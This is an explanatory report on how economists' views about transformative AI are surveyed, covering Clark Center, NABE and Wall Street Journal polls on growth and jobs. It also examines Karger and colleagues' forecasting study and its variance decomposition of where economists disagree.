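# What economists expect from transformative AI: surveys on growth, jobs and catastrophic risk

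## What economists are asked about AI and how the answers are collected

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody has yet observed its effects, so the evidence consists of models, historical comparisons and economists' judgement. Since 2023, polling organisations have asked panels of economists to respond to statements about AI, and forecasting researchers have asked them for numerical forecasts of growth, work and inequality, sometimes decades ahead. A few panels that include economists among other groups have also estimated the probability of a catastrophe. There is far more evidence on growth and jobs than on catastrophe.

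Most of the questions concern the United States, and the answers come in the units of national statistics.

### The measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. GDP growth is the yearly percentage rise in that total after inflation. It can vary widely from quarter to quarter. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) puts US growth at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth rising from 0.1% to 4% and falling back to 0.2% within 2025. Because a single quarter's growth is weak evidence about AI's effect, long-range surveys ask about averages.

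Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for the average over five years. Theirs is a forecasting study that compares economists with AI experts, practised forecasters and the public. The figure they wanted is the constant yearly rate that would carry GDP from its level at the start of 2025 to its level at the start of 2030:

growth = (GDP in 2030 ÷ GDP in 2025)^(1/5) − 1

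The recent US average on this measure is 2.39%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. An economist who answers "2.5%" is therefore predicting a figure close to the recent average and noticeably above these forecasts.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and it is economists' usual measure of technical progress. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that the output of private businesses outside farming rose 2.6% in 2025, while their combined inputs of labour and capital rose 1.7%. TFP growth, the part of output growth that the extra inputs cannot account for, was 0.8% (the figures are rounded). TFP grew by an average of 1.0% a year in 2019–25, compared with 0.6% in 2007–19.

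The distinction between GDP growth and TFP growth matters for AI in particular, because a boom in data centre building can raise GDP growth for years without changing TFP growth. Building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, since construction and equipment count as output. TFP rises only if the economy then gets more out of the same workers and machines.

The main long-run measure of work is the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. The US rate covers civilians aged 16 and over who are not in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. In October 2026, 170.7 million of 275.7 million people, or 61.9%, were in the labour force, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate was 62.6% in January 2025.

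Unemployment is the more familiar measure, but it can miss people whom technology has pushed out of work, because it counts only those without a job who have looked for one in the past four weeks. A worker who gives up looking is no longer counted. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4% even as the labour force shrank by 178,000 people and participation slipped to 61.8%. However, participation also falls when a population ages and more people retire, so a forecast of lower participation is only partly a forecast about AI.

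Inequality has no single standard measure. Karger and colleagues chose the share of household wealth that the richest tenth of households own, which was 71.2% in 2023.

### What a percentage point is worth

Forecasts of 2.5% and 3.5% yearly growth imply quite different levels of output after a generation, because each year's growth builds on the last. Output that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

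| Yearly growth | Years for output to double | Output after 25 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 | 152 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 185 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 236 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 70,600 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a plain-language summary of the study by Karger and colleagues, converts the middle rows into dollars. Growth of about 2.5% gives a US economy of $43.7 trillion in 2050, and growth of about 3.5% gives one of $54.7 trillion. The second figure is larger than the first by roughly the same proportion as the US economy has grown since 2016.

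The bottom row shows what writers on AI call explosive growth, which is around 30% a year, or roughly ten times the recent rate. It is a real position in the debate, though no survey median for economists comes near it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares published growth scenarios, takes the figure from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggested that growth could reach 30% or more by the end of the decade. At 30% a year, the economy would double in less than three years.

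Readers often mistake a gain in the level of GDP for an annual growth rate. The same comparison of scenarios includes an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that widespread use of AI could eventually raise annual world GDP by 7% over ten years. The 7% is the total gain by the end of the decade. It would add a little under 0.7 of a percentage point to growth each year, which is a respectable effect but about one fortieth of what explosive growth would require.

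### Three questions that run together

Arguments about AI and the economy often stall because people are answering different questions. The first is what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Computer scientists study this with benchmarks, and forecasters collect predictions about it. The second is how AI with those capabilities would affect output, jobs and incomes. The third is whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In this report, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of people within five years, up to and including extinction, unless a study sets its own definition.

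Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Transformative AI is defined by its economic effects, so a system that outperformed every human expert would not qualify if no firm used it. Laws, habits, costs and the time it takes to reorganise a business can all delay or limit a capability's effect on GDP. Karger and colleagues designed their survey around this gap between capability and economic effect. They told respondents that their scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it, and they counted a capability only if a system could perform the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. Their own list of entangled questions also includes capability and economic effects, but its third item is policy. In their questions on economic outcomes, they did not ask for the probability of a catastrophe.

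The question about catastrophe is the least connected to the others. A person could consistently expect very capable AI, modest growth and a serious risk of disaster. It is a mistake to infer a low estimate of risk from a modest growth forecast, or the reverse.

The distinction matters because governments act on the answers separately. A finance ministry needs a growth rate to judge how much debt the country can carry. A labour ministry needs to know how many people may leave work. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that one percentage point of labour force participation is about 2.76 million Americans. Karger and colleagues note that small adjustments to existing programmes may be enough if AI advances slowly, whereas rapid progress would require governments to prepare for a possible deep fall in participation. An employment forecast does not help a society decide how much growth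 to give up to lower the risk of catastrophe.

### Three ways of asking

In the quickest format, economists say how far they agree with a statement, which might be "AI will substantially raise US economic growth over the next ten years." Each picks an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle. The Clark Center's US Economic Experts Panel, a standing panel of leading economists, works this way. Busy and eminent people will answer because it takes them only minutes, and the result shows which way the profession leans.

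The agree-or-disagree format cannot show how large an effect economists expect. One economist may read "substantially" as 0.3 of a percentage point and another as three points, so they could tick opposite boxes while expecting the same growth rate. "Uncertain" is even less informative, because it covers both economists who have no opinion and those who have thought hard and see a wide range of outcomes. Nobody can grade the answers afterwards either, because there is no agreed point at which growth becomes substantial.

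Asking for numbers, usually a median, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile, removes the ambiguity. For example, an economist might forecast average growth for 2030–34 with a median of 2.4%, a 10th percentile of 1% and a 90th percentile of 4%. She thinks growth is as likely to be above 2.4% as below it. She also sees a 10% chance that it falls below 1%, a 10% chance that it exceeds 4% and an 80% chance that it lands in between. In 2035, researchers can check her forecast against actual growth.

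The answers still leave out two things. The first is what economists expect beyond the outer percentiles. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% at the corresponding percentile if they thought a growth question might become meaningless, for example because human economic activity had ceased. But an economist who gives that outcome a 5% chance has nowhere to enter it, because the lowest percentile on the form is the 10th. Her three numbers could be identical to those of a colleague who thinks the chance is zero.

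The other is disagreement within the group. If nine economists forecast 2% growth and a tenth forecasts 30%, the median is 2%. Researchers like medians because one typing error or eccentric forecast can't distort the result much. But the median also doesn't show minority views, which in this field are often the ones people are arguing about. Some studies therefore also pool everyone's full range of forecasts into one distribution, which still shows the tenth economist's forecast.

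A plain numerical forecast is also unconditional. It assumes no particular scenario, so it combines a belief about whether very capable AI will arrive with a belief about how it would affect the economy. For simplicity, two hypothetical economists each forecast the average of their growth expectations, weighted by probability. Anna gives very capable AI a 10% chance, and expects 7% growth if it arrives and 2% if it does not. Ben gives it a 50% chance, and expects 3% growth with it and 2% without. Both forecast 2.5% growth.

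Anna: 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.5%

Ben: 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 2% = 2.5%

Anna and Ben give identical unconditional forecasts, but Anna doubts the technology while Ben doubts its economic power. Evidence that would change one's mind might not change the other's.

A conditional forecast assumes that a stated scenario comes true. For example, a researcher might ask economists, "Suppose that by 2035 AI can do any office task as well and as cheaply as a person. What will growth be over the following five years?" The researcher also asks how likely the scenario is, which separates economists' views on AI's progress from their views on its effects. Karger and colleagues did this with three scenarios. In the most advanced, the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

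This format is the most informative and the easiest to misquote. Anna's 7% is what she expects in a world she thinks improbable, so the headline "economist predicts 7% growth" would misrepresent her forecast. Respondents may also interpret the same scenario differently. If a paragraph covers software, science and household robots, one reader may picture brilliant programs with clumsy machines, while another pictures both working well. And if the scenario never happens, nobody can check whether the forecast was accurate.

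Detail also costs time. The survey by Karger and colleagues took respondents eight hours on average, and that limits who will sit through it.

### Which economists

"Economists" in a headline can mean at least three groups. Academic specialists publish on AI, or more broadly on growth and technological change. They know the models and the history of earlier technologies best, but those who study AI may have chosen it because they already thought it important. Prominent generalists are Nobel laureates and other highly ranked scholars, whose expertise may be in trade, banking or taxation. Business economists work for banks, companies and forecasting firms. They follow orders, hiring and investment closely, usually over horizons of a year or two, so they are better placed to report on current AI adoption than to predict the economy of 2050.

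Which economists a survey reaches tends to depend on its format. Karger and colleagues invited all the economists who met their criteria for prominence, which drew on Nobel Prizes, author rankings and membership of the Clark Center panel. Two of them are in the final sample of 69, along with 24 economists who work on AI and 43 who work on growth and technology. The study is therefore good evidence about the views of specialists but almost none about those of prominent economists, which are easier to find in short polls that ask whether they agree with a statement.

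Many studies also report a figure for "experts" that includes people who aren't economists. In their opening summary, Karger and colleagues report that experts forecast growth of around 4% by 2050 under the rapid scenario. The median forecast was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI industry and policy professionals.

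## Opinion polls of economists on growth and jobs

The Clark Center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, runs US and European panels. Panellists rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. The Center publishes both a plain count of the votes and one weighted by confidence.

### Growth

In late 2025 both panels voted on the statement that adopting AI will substantially raise growth in real income per person in the US and Western Europe within ten years. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports almost the same results for the US and European panels. A little under half of the panellists agreed, about half were uncertain, and very few disagreed. In 2023 the panels had voted on a similar statement about a later period.

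| Panel and date | Period of growth | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 | about 2033–53 | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| US, late 2025 | about 2025–35 | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe, 2023 | about 2033–53 | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| Europe, late 2025 | about 2025–35 | 44% | 50% | 6% |

These shares give more weight to confident votes and combine strong agreement or disagreement with the milder kind. The weighting makes little difference. The Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* lists every US vote from 2023. Of the panellists, 18 agreed (47%), 19 were uncertain (50%) and one disagreed (3%). In its European count that year, 17 agreed, 21 were uncertain and one disagreed.

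Weighting by confidence has an odd effect on "uncertain" votes, because a panellist who is sure that nobody can know the answer counts heavily. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford gave her "uncertain" the maximum confidence of 10 and wrote, "I am confident that this is uncertain." Richard Thaler of Chicago gave his a 1, commenting that a large effect seemed unlikely. Her vote counted ten times as much as his, and the published total does not distinguish her agnosticism from his mild scepticism.

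The 2023 polls also included a stronger statement, that AI would raise growth substantially more than the internet had over the previous two decades. Only eight of 38 US panellists and five of 39 European ones agreed. Most were uncertain, and several pointed out that economists still disagree about how much the internet raised growth. Transformative AI would raise growth by much more than the statement requires.

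### How large an increase

A few panellists volunteered numbers. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told the Clark Center that AI would more likely than not raise productivity growth by at least half a percentage point a year. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics expected 0.6 to 1.3 points and called that significant. Forecasters expect the US economy to grow by 2.0% a year in the medium run. If all the extra productivity turned into output, Reis's range would raise that to between 2.6% and 3.3%. At 3.3% the economy would double in 21 years rather than 35, which is a large gain by the standards of economic policy but far below explosive growth.

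Nobody knows whether the other panellists had similar numbers in mind. Antonio Fatás of the business school INSEAD thought growth would probably be higher "by an amount which is not that large", and said the answer depended on the word "substantial". The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines an effect as substantial if it makes "a difference that matters for the behavior involved". That definition works for a question about whether a tax would change what people buy, but it helps little with growth, where there is no particular behaviour to look at.

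"Increase" is also ambiguous unless a baseline is given. In 2023 John Vickers of Oxford assumed a comparison with a world without AI. Jan Eeckhout of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona was certain that AI would raise growth on that comparison but unsure whether growth would exceed that of past decades. The answer can easily be yes on one baseline and no on the other. If AI added half a percentage point to the 1.7% growth that forecasters expect for the US in the long run, growth would be 2.2%, which is higher than without AI but below the recent average of 2.39%.

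Business economists are more uniformly optimistic, at least in words. The National Association for Business Economics (NABE) surveyed 152 members in January and February 2026. In its *Economic Policy Survey* (2026), 74% expected AI to increase productivity growth moderately over the next three to five years, 12% expected a significant boost, and only 11% expected little or no effect. *Chief economists have clear ideas about where AI will boost productivity* (Grosskurth and Di Battista, 2026) reports that the chief economists surveyed for the World Economic Forum's January 2026 outlook expected meaningful gains sooner, within a year or two in the largest economies.

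Grosskurth and Di Battista include only one economy-wide forecast, and it is surprisingly small. It comes from Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon and president of NABE, who was optimistic mainly about timing and told them that most of the gains would probably arrive within three to five years. He cited his firm's estimate that AI could raise labour productivity by 1.5% to 3% over the next decade. That is about 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points a year, less than the half-point that Blanchard thinks more likely than not.

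In May 2023 the Centre for Macroeconomics and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CfM-CEPR) asked their European panel how AI would affect global growth over the coming decade. *The impact of artificial intelligence on growth and employment*, by Ilzetzki and Jain, reports that most panellists expected growth to reach 4–6% a year, compared with an average of 4% over the past few decades. That range runs from no gain to two extra percentage points, so it is compatible with almost every view short of explosive growth.

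Nearly 60% of economists in a February 2026 Clark Center poll expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, according to *Divergent*, a commentary by the asset manager Robeco. The neutral rate is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. The poll is indirect evidence about growth expectations because, in standard models, people who expect to be much richer save less and borrow more, which pushes the rate up. An economist who expected a very large and lasting rise in growth would therefore usually expect a higher neutral rate, although other forces could offset it.

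### Jobs

The US panel was even more uncertain about unemployment. In May 2026 it voted on the statement that AI will lead to a substantial increase in unemployment rates in advanced countries over the next ten years. The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* reports that, weighted by confidence, 9% agreed, 25% disagreed and almost two-thirds were uncertain. Chicago Booth Review later covered the results in *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

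The 9% figure doesn't include everyone who is worried about work. Several panellists told the Clark Center that they expected workers to leave the labour force or lose wages, neither of which needs to raise the unemployment rate. Erik Hurst of Chicago wrote that technologies which displace labour have historically lowered participation without changing the unemployment rate. James Stock of Harvard also thought that workers with obsolete skills would be more likely to drop out of the labour force. Kenneth Judd of Stanford expected substantial wage losses for many workers and early retirement for some older ones. On the European panel, Elias Papaioannou of London Business School was unsure about unemployment but firmly expected participation to fall.

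The effect may also vary by country. José Scheinkman of Columbia expected AI to raise unemployment where wages are rigid, and to hold down or cut wages elsewhere. If he is right, no single answer to a statement about "advanced countries" would be accurate for all of them.

The panel was more willing to take a view on pay. Just over half agreed that AI would reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, while 13% disagreed and 36% were uncertain. Robert Shimer of Chicago agreed but added that other high-skilled workers would gain, so agreeing does not necessarily mean expecting average high-skilled pay to fall. Panellists agreed most about education, with 69% expecting AI to make the returns to studying substantially harder to predict.

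The business economists in the NABE survey seem more pessimistic. Of them, 48% expected AI to reduce employment modestly over three to five years, 27% expected little or no effect, and 13% expected a modest increase. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between their 48% and the Clark panel's 9%. A modest effect is more plausible than a substantial one, and employment also falls when people leave work without being counted as unemployed.

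*The Wall Street Journal* surveyed 16 economists and published the results on 9 June 2026 as *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (Furman, 2026). All 15 who answered expected AI to raise productivity. On jobs, eight expected no net change, five a net loss and two a net gain. The five who expected a net loss were Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo, Justin Wolfers and Bharat Chandar. The same five expected AI to replace workers more than complement them and to reduce demand for white-collar work.

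Chandar explains his vote in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. The question had no time horizon, so he assumed one of about 50 years, and he took "net jobs" to mean the participation rate among people of prime working age. He expects that rate to fall mainly because AI will make people rich enough to work less, and he doubts that most people will be unable to find jobs.

Chandar argues that higher wages affect work in two opposing ways. They make people richer, so people can afford more free time (the income effect), but they also make each hour of work more rewarding (the substitution effect). People might therefore work more or less when wages rise. Income from shares or government payments has only the income effect, because it makes people richer without raising the reward for an extra hour's work. If AI shifts much of the economy's income from wages to capital, and ordinary people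 receive a good share of it, Chandar expects fewer of them to choose to work. He admits that history only partly supports this, since people in rich countries work much less than they did in the mid-19th century, but mostly through shorter hours.

His vote is therefore in the same category as those of economists who may fear mass displacement. He suspects that the "no change" votes are just as mixed, since some of the eight probably meant that the effect would be very small and others that it was very uncertain. A 5–8–2 split among people using different time horizons and definitions is weak evidence about how many jobs AI will eliminate.

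### Whether opinion has moved

The Clark Center's growth polls had almost the same results in 2023 and late 2025, but the statements covered different periods. The 2023 statement was about growth in the two decades after an initial ten years of AI use, and the 2025 statement was about the next ten years. If panellists read both carefully, about the same proportion now expects a substantial gain much sooner, which would mean the panel has become more optimistic.

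Some panellists apparently misread the period covered by the first question. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley correctly took it to mean 2033 to 2053. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, the only European panellist to disagree, objected that ten years was far too fast for any invention to change GDP. Eric Maskin of Harvard was uncertain because a substantial gain might take more than ten years. Both objections fit the 2025 wording better than the wording they were answering, so the comparison between the two questions is weak evidence.

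Some economists also changed their minds in opposite directions, which the stable totals do not show. Blanchard was uncertain in 2023, when he warned that apparent breakthroughs do not always raise measured productivity, but he agreed in 2025. Acemoglu went from uncertain to disagreeing because, he told the Clark Center, applications capable of raising productivity "aren't around yet" and complex organisations would take time to adopt them.

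Economists' views on jobs show more sign of changing, though most of the evidence comes from interviews. In April 2026 *The New York Times* reported that most economists still saw little evidence of AI disrupting the job market but had begun to take seriously the possibility that it soon would. The article, reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026), reports that they had tended to blame rising graduate unemployment on interest rates and to suspect companies of using AI as an excuse for layoffs. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago said he was sceptical until late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could work through a problem step by step. He then began to think AI might be an event on the scale of the industrial revolution.

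Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist, warned in March 2026 that if a recession came within a few years, it could bring far larger job losses than those after the 2008 financial crisis, though she did not put a probability on this (Harvard Gazette, *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who has studied early signs of AI's effect on young workers, complained of "flying blind" for lack of timely evidence on where AI creates value and where it disrupts work.

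The polls are compatible with this shift but do not measure it, because they put different questions to different groups. Most of the CfM-CEPR panel thought in 2023 that AI was unlikely to affect employment in rich countries. By 2026, most of the Clark Center's US panel would not rule out a substantial rise in unemployment, and nearly half of NABE's respondents expected a modest fall in employment. Many of the people in the *Times* article also study AI for a living. A good number of economists have probably gone from doubting that AI will reduce employment to thinking it might, but there is much less sign that they now expect it to.

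### Transformative AI and catastrophe

Polls of this kind can hardly detect a belief in transformative AI, because an economist who expects 30% growth can only tick "strongly agree", the same answer as one who expects 3.5%. The polls also cover only the next ten years, so someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2040s, after businesses have spent years reorganising around it, could consistently disagree that growth will rise substantially by 2035.

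The Clark Center's 2025 and 2026 polls on growth and jobs contain no question about mass deaths or extinction, and neither do the eight earlier AI polls it lists, on subjects from market power to the European Union's AI Act. The closest is a statement put to the European panel that AI is likely to create "deep challenges for society" that will be difficult to anticipate, plan for and contain. The statement covers labour markets, politics, disinformation, privacy, crime and warfare together, so a panellist could agree because of disinformation alone. In the 2023 growth poll, Christopher Udry of Northwestern agreed that AI would raise growth and added "that or take over the world" with a smiley.

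Economists' answers about growth and jobs don't show what they expect about catastrophic risk, because many respondents may leave disasters out on purpose. Chandar says that he held everything else fixed in his answers to the *Journal*, including whether AI stays aligned with human interests, and that most economists seem to do the same in such projections. For that reason, he would hesitate to bet much money on his own forecast. He writes that he is much less uncertain about the labour market than about AI's social and political effects.

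## Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected US growth to average 2.5% a year over 2025–29, or 3.3% under the rapid scenario. Such modest forecasts could reflect doubts about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. A few years of rapid AI progress should substantially change the forecasts only if the doubts are mainly about the technology.

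In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) described the arguments that kept recurring at a conference on AI and concluded that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought people differed mainly over how fast capabilities would progress, and much less over AI's current impact, how fast it spreads, or how readily its services can replace human ones. Karger and colleagues quote this conclusion, but they tested it on their own respondents and reached the opposite one.

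### Comparing published forecasts

A month after the conference, Cunningham (2025) tabulated 14 published forecasts and their assumptions in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. The forecasts of extra growth from AI range from 0.07 percentage points a year, in a paper by Daron Acemoglu, to 30 points, in a model from the research group Epoch AI. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some are for TFP and others for labour productivity or world output, but these differences cannot explain such a large gap.

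Assumptions about capabilities clearly explain a lot of the disagreement. Acemoglu starts from an estimate that 20% of US work tasks are exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI affects only 4.6% of tasks. Several of the other low forecasts, including those of the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank, adapt his method. The high forecasts assume that machines will eventually be able to do nearly everything. Like Cunningham, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* argues that the gap exists largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, and most economists do not. It also points out that the low estimates consider only models of roughly GPT-4's ability.

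But this explanation does not fit the whole table. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure, without assuming AGI. According to Karger and colleagues, their estimates depend on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate, which are mostly economic questions.

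A deeper problem with using published forecasts to explain why people disagree is that most of them are conditional. A researcher picks an assumption about AI and works out what follows, so comparing forecasts tends to make the assumptions look decisive, whatever the researchers themselves believe. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch model, has said that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. The 18% growth in a paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh comes from one of three scenarios, another of which is business as usual. Cunningham's table is good evidence that capability assumptions drive models' results, but weaker evidence of why the people who build them disagree.

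### Splitting up the variance

Karger and colleagues asked each economist directly for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person one day, and in the moderate scenario it can do almost all of those that take five days. The researchers also asked for 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts of growth, both unconditionally and assuming the rapid scenario. They then measured how much the forecasts varied and split that variance by source.

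They began by fitting a probability distribution to each economist's three numbers. For growth they used a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Consider an imaginary economist who gives the group's typical answers. Her unconditional percentiles are 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0%, and her percentiles under the rapid scenario are 1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5%. The curves that fit have variances of about 1.4 and 2.8 respectively. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is in squared percentage points.)

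For slow and moderate progress, the survey asked only for a central forecast and not for the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the researchers inferred a distribution for the two scenarios combined. The unconditional forecast has to be a mixture of the rapid forecast and the forecast for everything else, weighted by probability. If our economist gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance, her average growth without it must be:

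(2.5% − 0.14 × 3.3%) ÷ 0.86 = 2.4%

The same reasoning gives a variance of about 1.0 for the combined slow and moderate case.

Next they pooled everyone's distributions. Within the rapid scenario, they gave more weight to economists who thought that scenario was likely. The pooled forecasts of GDP growth in 2030 had a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points, or a variance of 2.23.

Finally, Karger and colleagues split this variance using the law of total variance, under which a population's variance equals the average variance within its groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. They applied it to scenarios and then to forecasters, which gave four components.

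| Component | What it measures | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios, within forecasters | Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Within scenarios, between forecasters | Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Between scenarios, within forecasters | Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
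| Between scenarios, between forecasters | Disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in growth forecasts comes from individual economists' own uncertainty, and a good part of that presumably has nothing to do with AI, since nobody knows when the next recession will come. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of it concerns what growth would be in a given scenario. Karger and colleagues therefore concluded, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects rather than its progress.

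Adding the survey's 52 AI industry and policy professionals to the pool hardly changes the result. For the combined group, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 15.5% of the variance in 2030 growth, and disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is accounts for 0.4%.

Economists disagree much more about work in 2050 than in 2030. Their disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance in labor force participation forecasts for 2050, up from 11.6% for 2030. Their 2050 forecasts for the same scenario have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, or roughly 12 million people at today's population.

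The raw answers, without any fitted curves, also support Karger and colleagues. Economists' forecasts did not converge when they were told to assume very capable AI. The middle half of their central forecasts for 2030 growth ran from 1.5% to 2.2% under slow progress and from 2.9% to 4.5% under rapid progress, a range more than twice as wide.

However, "disagreement about the effects of highly capable AI" describes only part of the 16.1%. According to the paper's appendix, 5.6 points come from the rapid scenario and 10.5 from the combined slow and moderate case, where some of the disagreement must be about population, trade and other ordinary influences on US growth. The 5.6 points are still many times the 0.3% for capabilities.

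### Why the share for capabilities is so small

The economists disagree about how fast AI will progress, so the 0.3% does not mean they nearly agree. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

The share is small because of how the method measures disagreement about capabilities. In the derivation by Karger and colleagues, that component equals:

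(spread of the probabilities)² × (growth gap)²

The spread is the standard deviation of economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario. The growth gap is the difference between pooled expected growth with and without the rapid scenario. The two are multiplied, so the result is tiny if either is small.

A calculation that is not in the paper illustrates how much this matters. If the spread is 0.10 and the gap is one percentage point, both close to what the survey found, the component is 0.10² × 1² = 0.01. That is 0.4% of the total variance of 2.23, about the same as the published figure. If the spread stayed at 0.10 but economists expected rapid AI to raise growth by ten points, the component would be 0.10² × 10² = 1.0. It would be a hundred times larger even though economists' views on AI's progress had not changed.

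That 1.0 would be nearly three times the 0.36 that disagreement within scenarios contributes to the actual results. The two would be equal at a gap of about six points. The percentage share would rise less, to about 7%, because a larger gap also magnifies each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen. The calculation holds disagreement within scenarios fixed, which favors Cunningham's position, since economists who expected huge effects would probably also disagree more about their size.

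An example in the paper's appendix confirms the formula. One imaginary forecaster gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4% in the same two cases. The spread in their probabilities is 0.15 and the pooled gap in growth is 5.4 points, so disagreement about capabilities contributes about 0.65 out of a total variance of 6.05. That is 11%, the figure Karger and colleagues report. Disagreement about growth within scenarios contributes only 3%. So the method can show that capabilities are the main source of disagreement, provided the forecasters think capabilities matter a great deal to growth.

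Most economists in the survey do not expect growth to be much higher in the rapid scenario, which supports Karger and colleagues. If an economist expects growth to be one percentage point higher in that scenario than otherwise, raising her probability of it from 6.7% to 20% would add 0.13 points to her growth forecast. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeated some of the questions in February 2026, provides some evidence of this small effect. The median economist there gave the rapid scenario 20%, twice the median in the main study, yet the median unconditional forecast for 2030 growth was 2.5% in both.

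For someone who expects 30% growth with rapid AI and 2% without, the same change of mind would raise expected growth by 3.7 percentage points. The importance of the disagreement about AI therefore depends on how much growth a person expects rapid AI to add. People at AI companies who expect explosive growth have good reason to see capabilities as the main issue, while economists who expect a one-point gain have good reason not to.

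The survey was also poorly suited to detecting this larger dispute. Karger and colleagues capped growth in the pooled distributions at 10% to stop a few outliers from dominating the variance, so a forecast of 30% counts the same as one of 10%. With growth of about 2.4% otherwise, the measured gap could not have gone much above 7.5 points even if every respondent had expected explosive growth. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme beliefs about capabilities.

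### Problems with the scenarios

How well the survey separates disagreement about AI from disagreement about economics depends on how fully the scenarios specify AI's abilities. Disagreement about any ability left unspecified is counted in the within-scenario share, so it looks like disagreement about economics.

Each scenario combines several kinds of progress, so respondents can interpret it differently. In Karger and colleagues' summary of the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Karger and colleagues think the resulting confusion was limited because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

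That is reassuring about the direction but not the amount. Two economists who discounted the robots, one slightly and the other almost completely, would expect very different things of the economy. The survey's forecasts for occupations are weak evidence that many did discount them. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% of the labour force to 57% by 2050, although robots in that scenario can help in any home. A preference for human carers could also explain the forecast.

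The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so it covers both a world that only just meets the description and one in which AI has gone far beyond it. An economist who expected no further progress would still have to choose the slow scenario, because it has no lower limit.

Combining slow and moderate progress also hides a large disagreement about capabilities. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Combining the two probably has only a modest effect on the results. If the spread in these probabilities is roughly 0.3, and the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 points, the formula above gives 0.03, or about 1.5% of the total variance. That is several times the published 0.3% but far below 16.1%.

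Karger and colleagues removed some economists' answers at this stage because the inferred variance for the combined case was negative, which is impossible. This happens when someone gives the rapid scenario a high probability and a wide range but keeps a narrow unconditional range. If the imaginary economist with typical answers had put 50% on the rapid scenario, that scenario alone would have contributed 1.4 to her unconditional variance, slightly more than the total. They report in the text that this removed 11% to 21% of economists' distributions, depending on the question, but a table in the appendix lists 6% to 16%, with 7% for growth in 2030. Economists who gave rapid AI a high probability were more likely to be removed, so the calculation may have lost some of those with the most unusual views about capabilities.

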